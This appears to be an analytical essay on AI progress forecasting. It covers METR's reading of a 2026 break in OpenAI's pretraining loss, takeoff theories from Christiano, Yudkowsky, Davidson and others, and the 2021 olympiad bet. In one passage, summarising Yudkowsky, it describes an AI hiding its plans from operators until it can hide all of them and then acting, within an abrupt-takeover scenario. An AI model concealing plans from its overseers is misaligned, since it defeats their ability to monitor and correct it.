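Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Two connected lines fit the data best if they meet in February 2026. Before then, loss falls by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rises from about 2% to about 14%.

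Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on METR's later work, puts OpenAI's new pace at four to ten times its old one, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even four times would be a larger change than METR found at Anthropic. At 0.156 a year, the loss falls by 0.078 in half a year. That would have taken about three and a half years at the old pace, so OpenAI would be three years ahead of its earlier trend.

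Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the one before. If each increase removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, for example, the first lowers it from 1.00 to 0.90 and the second only to 0.81. If loss starts falling faster, the cause could be faster growth in computing power, better training methods or data, an unusually slow period beforehand, or a measurement error.

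These measurements are uncertain for several reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch could make progress before 2026 look flatter than it was. The switch could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

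### Two years of delayed work

The slow period is the most important part of the graph. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. OpenAI improved its models greatly in that time, but almost entirely through later stages of training. The exception is GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025 that already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 would have in 2026. A trend line fitted only to record-setting models would fall faster before 2026 than METR's does, and the break would be smaller.

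In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the slow period explains the fast one. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to where METR's two lines meet, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up more than once.

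gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others need to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. That seems fair. OpenAI's failure to scale up its pretraining was common knowledge before the figures came out, and the explanation requires no new source of progress.

A catch-up can easily make the loss fall seven times faster after the break than before it. On METR's fit, the loss fell by about 0.066 in the last three years before the break and by 0.078 in the first six months after it, an average of 0.041 a year over the three and a half years. If OpenAI's researchers found improvements at that steady rate, but the company could use only about half of them until 2026, when it caught up, the loss would follow METR's two lines even though the rate of discovery never changed.

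AI Impacts' measure gives a jump of zero when progress only returns to an older trend. To apply that rule here, we would need to know how fast OpenAI's loss was falling before the slow period. The series begins with GPT-3.5, shortly before GPT-4, so it includes almost no earlier trend. The data can show that 2026 was fast compared with the preceding three years, but not whether OpenAI is ahead of where steady pretraining would have taken it.

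Figures on the computing power used for each model would help show what changed at OpenAI. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve of loss against computing power, OpenAI had mainly resumed scaling up. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods also improved. Even then, the improvement could come from two years of ordinary human research that OpenAI applied all at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. This forecast doesn't explain the fall that began in February 2026.

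### Anthropic's loss as a comparison

A second company's loss curve partly tests gw's explanation, because a company that had no slow period should have nothing to catch up on. Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper responds to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use loss to set common limits on how far they advance before their safety work catches up.

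Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of their losses can't be compared directly.

The comparison supports gw on the main point. The break is sharp at OpenAI, which had a long flat stretch, and much fainter at Anthropic, which didn't. But if Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, something other than a backlog at OpenAI sped up pretraining at Anthropic, and it may have contributed at OpenAI too. Possible causes include faster growth in computing power, better methods and help from AI, although METR's assessment counts against the first at Anthropic.

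### Why the capability indices did not break with the loss

OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in early 2026. The ECI did not, and neither did the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November update. METR had reason to expect a similar break in all three, since a model that predicts text better is probably more capable in other ways. On 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

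According to Techkoll's account of the note, a model's benchmark results depend on the quality of its predictions, which the loss measures, and on how effectively it uses additional output, for example by working through a problem in writing before it answers. The ECI and the MCI both let models use output flexibly, so they measure the two abilities together. The balance between these abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

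An invented example shows how one measure can break while another holds steady.

| Points gained per year | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From better prediction | 2 | 12 |
| From better use of output | 12 | 2 |
| Total on the capability index | 14 | 14 |

Gains from prediction become six times as large, but the index rises by 14 points a year throughout.

The opposite happened between two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Lorica notes that they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At the ECI's pace before 2024, those 22 points would have taken more than two and a half years. Someone who followed only the loss would have missed the largest change in AI progress in those years. Kaplan makes the same point about loss in general, and Techkoll quotes Kaplan's finding that large-scale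 reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities but hardly changed loss.

METR's explanation works only if gains from using output slowed at about the time that gains from prediction sped up. That would be quite a coincidence if the two changes were unrelated. OpenAI moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining could explain both, but nobody has published figures that show this happened. Researchers could test METR's explanation directly by giving OpenAI's successive models problems that they must answer without any written reasoning. If METR is right, those scores should rise faster from early 2026, even though the ECI did not.

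Another, simpler explanation for part of the mismatch may be that the ECI frontier follows only the best model from any company. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic had taken the lead. When another company catches up to the leader, its own curve can break sharply without moving the frontier.

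## What each observation implies for theories of AI takeoff

AI progress has beaten many forecasts, and its pace changed at least once, in 2024. Whether these observations support a theory of takeoff depends on what the theory predicted for the years before takeoff. The main theories are hard to compare because some describe what AI will be able to do and others describe what will happen to the economy.

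### A gradual takeoff or an abrupt one

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano proposed a test of gradual takeoff. Takeoff counts as gradual if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles (19% growth a year) before the first one-year period in which it doubles (100%). Christiano predicts that this will happen. World output currently doubles about every 25 years (just under 3% a year).

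Christiano argues that anyone who can build a very useful machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that people would have wanted that one too. AI should therefore be transforming the economy before it is superintelligent. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, although it means that AI has large effects sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

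Eliezer Yudkowsky expects economic output to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ends it. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he describes growth of 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds, with no period of very fast growth beforehand.

Some of Yudkowsky's reasons concern the economy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the technology works, and AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes months. Other reasons concern AI's behaviour, which could change a lot after a small gain in ability. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious, but it might act once it could hide all of them.

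Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. The number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, so they should find such improvements early and a few at a time. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs products for years before opening a sales department. Its sales then leap, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before.

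Yudkowsky accepts that AI developers have different aims from evolution. But humans evolved through few genetic changes, so he thinks small design changes can greatly increase general ability, and that AI developers might find such a change too. Christiano's reply is a good reason to give the evolutionary precedent little weight, but it doesn't rule out such a change in AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano have a similar disagreement about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky asks why computer chips should keep improving at their old pace if their designers think a million times faster than people. Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the speed-up should begin gradually.

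### Takeoffs in which AI speeds up AI research

A continuous takeoff can still be short. The researcher Tom Davidson models one that takes only a few years because AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI.

An example with invented figures shows how AI progress can accelerate sharply without a discontinuity. Suppose AI's ability doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before because better AI does better research. The second doubling takes 8.4 months and the third 5.9. Any number of doublings would take less than 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years, in total. Ability doubles in the first year, triples in the second and grows about fifteenfold in the third, with no jump in the curve.

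The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, builds its forecasts on the same mechanism. Its model predicts when AI will fully automate programming, then automate AI research, and finally become superintelligent. In the model, progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research.

On both accounts, the pace should begin to rise before AI can replace human researchers. This is the clearest prediction any of the theories makes about the years before takeoff, and researchers can check it against the kind of data METR and Epoch AI collect.

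### Fast AI in a slow economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, regardless of benchmark results. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argues that people wrongly treat several steps as one. A company can automate a task without automating the whole process it belongs to, and automating the process may not speed up progress. Even AI that improves itself need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

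Narayanan gives programming as a precedent. Over the previous year, AI had come to write nearly all the code at many companies, but they still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster. He expects the same in other jobs, with AI doing any task that people can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He therefore predicts that even full automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause a discontinuity.

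In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. But for the next 10 to 15 years, they consider economic growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. If the whole world grew at 4% to 5%, output would take 14 to 18 years to double, so Christiano's four-year doubling would not happen during those 10 to 15 years.

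In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work.

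Yudkowsky and Narayanan expect opposite futures but similar economic statistics for the years before takeoff. AI had caused no large change in GDP by late 2026, which fits both theories. It is also consistent with Christiano's prediction, which concerns the order of two doublings of economic output and doesn't specify when the first will happen.

### The theories against the observations

The table gives a judgment of what each observation implies for each theory, assuming the observation comes before takeoff and concerns a broad measure of AI ability. "Jump" refers only to jumps that are large compared with the usual scatter around the trend.

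| Theory | AI beats forecasts | The pace changes | Progress jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano:** growth accelerates in stages | Neutral. Smooth progress also beats forecasts. | Favours it if AI's help with research is the cause, because moderate help should come first. Otherwise neutral. | Counts against it, because jumps should be rare where many people are trying to make progress. |
| **Yudkowsky:** an abrupt change comes late | Neutral about takeoff, but fits his view that the future is hard to predict. | Mostly neutral. He allows for early AI help but doesn't need it. | Favours it if one new idea is the cause. |
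| **Davidson:** takeoff is continuous but takes only a few years | Neutral. Only the starting date moves. | Favours it if AI's help is the cause. Otherwise neutral. | Counts slightly against it, because the model is smooth. |
| **AI Futures Project:** progress accelerates once AI does AI research | Neutral, unless the forecast came from its own model. | Favours it if AI's help is the cause, since this is its central prediction. | Neutral. The theory needs a rising pace, not a jump. |
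| **Narayanan and Kapoor:** economic uptake is slow | Neutral for test scores. Faster use of AI at work than forecast counts slightly against it. | Mostly neutral, but counts slightly against it if automating research tasks is the cause. | Neutral, unless the jump is in productivity or output. |

The entries are judgements, and proponents of these theories might dispute some of them. For instance, one could argue that a change of pace with no link to AI research still supports Yudkowsky's theory, because it shows that trends in AI are unreliable. Still, almost all the entries in the first column are neutral, and most in the second depend on the cause.

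### Why beaten forecasts mostly concern dates

Suppose takeoff begins when an index of AI ability reaches 200. The index is at 100, and a forecaster who expects a gain of 10 points a year predicts takeoff in ten years. If the index actually gains 15 points a year, takeoff begins in under seven years, more than three years earlier than forecast. But the faster gains don't show whether progress above 200 will be continuous or discontinuous.

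One argument against this is that, on Christiano's theory, AI has large effects before superintelligence in a slow takeoff and hardly any in a fast one, so surprisingly strong early AI should favour a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the date of superintelligence is fixed. If early AI arrives sooner than expected, superintelligence may too, and the time between them may be as short as before. He seems to be right. Early AI would support Christiano only if its effects were larger than expected at a given distance from superintelligence, and nobody yet knows how far away superintelligence is.

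The date superintelligence arrives can also matter for takeoff, because an early date leaves little time for gradual growth first. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published in November 2026, Christiano said that superintelligence had perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down. World output is still growing nowhere near the 19% a year needed to double in four years. If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027, output could double over four years before it doubled in one only if the economy took years to respond.

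AI progress that beats forecasts can make a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's test, even if the shape of the capability curve doesn't change, because the economy has less time to grow beforehand. His prediction of a slow takeoff could still pass the test because factories and power stations take years to build, but that has little to do with his original argument that AI will improve gradually.

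*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing very little chance of a transition "that looks smooth". In context, Christiano is talking about how well people will manage the transition and the likely need to slow it down, so the remark should not be read as agreement with Yudkowsky's theory.

The clearest exception is a forecast that comes from a theory of takeoff. If the theory gives a result a low probability and the result occurs, the theory is probably wrong in some way, and its predictions about takeoff may be wrong for the same reason. Most forecasts of AI progress, such as a panel's median for a benchmark, do not come from a theory of takeoff.

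### Why the cause of a trend break matters

A trend break is more relevant to continuity, but only if its cause would operate again at takeoff. Suppose three companies double their pace of progress in year 2. One has AI that has started doing useful research, one discovered a new training method, and one received a single large investment in computing power. The table gives invented figures for each company's pace as a multiple of its old pace.

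| Cause of the break | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A new training method | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A burst of spending | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At the end of year 2, the three companies' graphs are identical, so someone who extends them without knowing the causes will be badly wrong about at least two of the companies.

AI's contribution to research is relevant to takeoff because it should grow as AI improves. It fits the gradual theories better than the abrupt ones. Christiano, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all expect AI to help moderately with research before it helps enormously, and a company whose AI has sped up its research by half or three-quarters seems to be in the early stage they describe. This is only mild evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since one scenario he sketched in 2021 begins with a laboratory tentatively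 using AI to help build smaller AIs.

A new training method is less direct evidence. Reasoning models roughly doubled the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but developers can't discover them a second time. They do show that one idea can change the trend, so a larger idea might one day change it abruptly. The likelihood of that depends on how often developers find ideas of each size. The 2024 acceleration adds one fairly small case to AI Impacts' historical record, in which large jumps are the exception.

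A burst of spending is the weakest evidence about takeoff, because spending can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. Large increases also haven't always caused jumps. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but had seen no very large jump.

The causes overlap, and people disagree about which one dominates. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers computing power for experiments a likely driver. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, but experiments are a separate use. If Tadepalli is right, much of the acceleration came from spending and will last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding computers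 at the same rate.

### The olympiad odds of 2021

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that could be answered before takeoff. This was difficult. Yudkowsky named several events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run, but these would happen very late, if at all. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest of six hard problems for school students.

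*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates of the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at an IMO from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's estimate was 8%, and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model sat two exams of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, missing only the sixth, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules.

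The exact wording had caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which allows several more months than requiring an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked to use the stricter version because his 8% estimate referred to it. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

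#### What the result showed about the forecasters

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so someone who had trusted the two equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after it happened. Christiano called this factor of two one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because the ratio in his favour would have been 92% / 84%, or about 1.1.

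Christiano had suggested that people double the weight they give Yudkowsky. That is a small update, but even it may be too large. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little, and withdrew his suggestion.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also both thought gold was unlikely, though Yudkowsky's 16% was closer. The domain experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a similar outcome 8.6%, almost the same as Christiano's estimate, so his error was common and someone could make it without holding his theory of takeoff.

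#### What it left open about takeoff

Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change challenges the argument that beaten forecasts are mostly evidence about timing, because a careful forecaster planned to revise his view of the shape of takeoff after a single surprise.

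Christiano's 8% chance of gold and 50% chance of a hard takeoff given gold imply a 4% chance of both. Gold then had a 13% chance given a hard takeoff (4 / 30) and a 6% chance otherwise (4 / 70). The likelihood ratio is 2.3, which makes gold about as strong a piece of evidence as the insider's surprise in the earlier example. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff should have fallen only from 30% to 28%.

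His reason was that a win would suggest AI progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the smooth scaling of machine learning, not that a win would be surprising. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so a determined team might make a sudden leap. He explains AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, in the same way. In a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says that rapid progress at Go was possible because people had invested so little in it.

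The actual cause only partly fits this reasoning. The medal came from the same kind of training that had already raised scores on many benchmarks. Wei said OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the task, so the medal was not mainly the work of a team attacking a neglected problem. But the training was a new method, not just a larger version of an old one. The case for Christiano's full update to 50% is therefore weaker than he expected, though some update still seems reasonable. He had also said he would update less if the AI failed to solve the hardest problems.

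The path to gold was fairly gradual too. AI had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, which gave observers a year's warning of the gold. Christiano had said that a silver or bronze medal would not surprise him much, and had put the probability of that outcome at about 20%. Two medals are too few to establish a trend, but the sequence resembles the pattern of slightly worse AI arriving before better AI.

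Christiano said the question had little bearing on whether one can extrapolate trends, because in 2021 there was almost no trend in olympiad results. He also said it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving was not crowded. Continuous progress in crowded fields is the central claim of his theory, so the best-known bet between the two camps barely tested their main disagreement.

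### Whether something is always continuous

Yudkowsky's broadest objection is that people can find a smooth curve behind any abrupt event. In his exchange with Christiano, he says some step of the process is always "continuous on some level". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Such precursors can always make progress look smooth in hindsight, even though they had little or no effect on the world.

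Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Progress is equally fast in both years on the right scale, but nobody knows at the time which scale is right.

Christiano replies that progress should be gradual in whatever people are trying to improve. Other features can change abruptly without contradicting him, as human intelligence did while evolution selected for something else. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. He named world output in advance as a measure of usefulness, so a smooth curve that someone finds afterwards in another measure would not confirm his prediction.

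This deals with hindsight, but Christiano may still have named the wrong measure. Yudkowsky thinks output is one of the few quantities that strongly tend to stay on trend, because regulation and slow adoption absorb most shocks. Output might therefore grow smoothly even while AI's abilities leap. The four-year doubling would then not occur and Christiano's prediction would fail, but steady output in earlier years would not have shown that a leap was coming.

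The objection also makes Yudkowsky's theory hard to test before takeoff. If smooth precursors are compatible with an abrupt end, ten more years of steady improvement in benchmark scores would hardly count against it. A theory that allows almost any observation also gains little support from any one of them. Christiano's theory is easier to test because some observations would clearly count against it, such as a large jump in a measure that thousands of well-funded people are trying to raise.

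### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before full automation. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier.

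Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of them all, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

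Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment of Anthropic as the biggest reason. They take it to mean that AI alone has raised the company's pace to 1.7 times its old level, and that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Across the wider set of predictions the project graded, events had been slower than in the scenario.

The update is therefore based on an observed change of pace and a claim about its cause. These play different roles in the group's forecasting methods.

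| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace at which AI's research judgement has improved, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the research speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
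| Davidson's simple model of a takeoff driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method depends only on the faster pace, and it gives a date in 2027 even if the cause is left open and the pace never rises again. The full model gives an earlier date, partly because it assumes that AI's help will keep growing. Its forecast becomes later when Lifland and colleagues also require it to match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because fewer of its fastest runs fit that estimate. Whether the cause strengthens over time matters most after the superhuman researcher arrives, when a constant pace and a rising one lead to very different takeoffs.

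The estimate of AI's contribution is also the least certain input. If progress speeds up to m times its old pace and AI causes a share s of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to 1 + s(m − 1) times the old one. With METR's figures of an 80% share and an overall pace of 1.9 times the old one, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times. If AI's share were only 40%, the result would be less than 1.4 times. Even at an 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace gives results from 1.2 to 2.6 times.

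Surprise did play a part, because a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by that month had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Unlike most misses, this one is informative about takeoff, because the forecast came from a model of takeoff with a stated probability. Both of the group's large revisions depended on how much AI would help before full automation. The group lengthened its timelines when it lowered its estimate of that help, and shortened them when METR's assessment suggested that AI was already helping a great deal.

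Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. If so, part of the sudden change in November was a change in forecasters' beliefs, which came months after the change in AI progress.

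Tadepalli's other objection is to the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often argue that AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. Tadepalli argues that METR's assessment should not change their minds, because it covers only the pace of AI development at one company. The objection doesn't affect the forecast for AI research itself, but it is a good reason to consider the 35% to 65% chance of AI that surpasses experts at virtually everything much less well supported.

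Forecasters who have seen the same evidence still differ. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both consider the gap between their probabilities fairly small and agree that even the lower probability calls for a serious plan.
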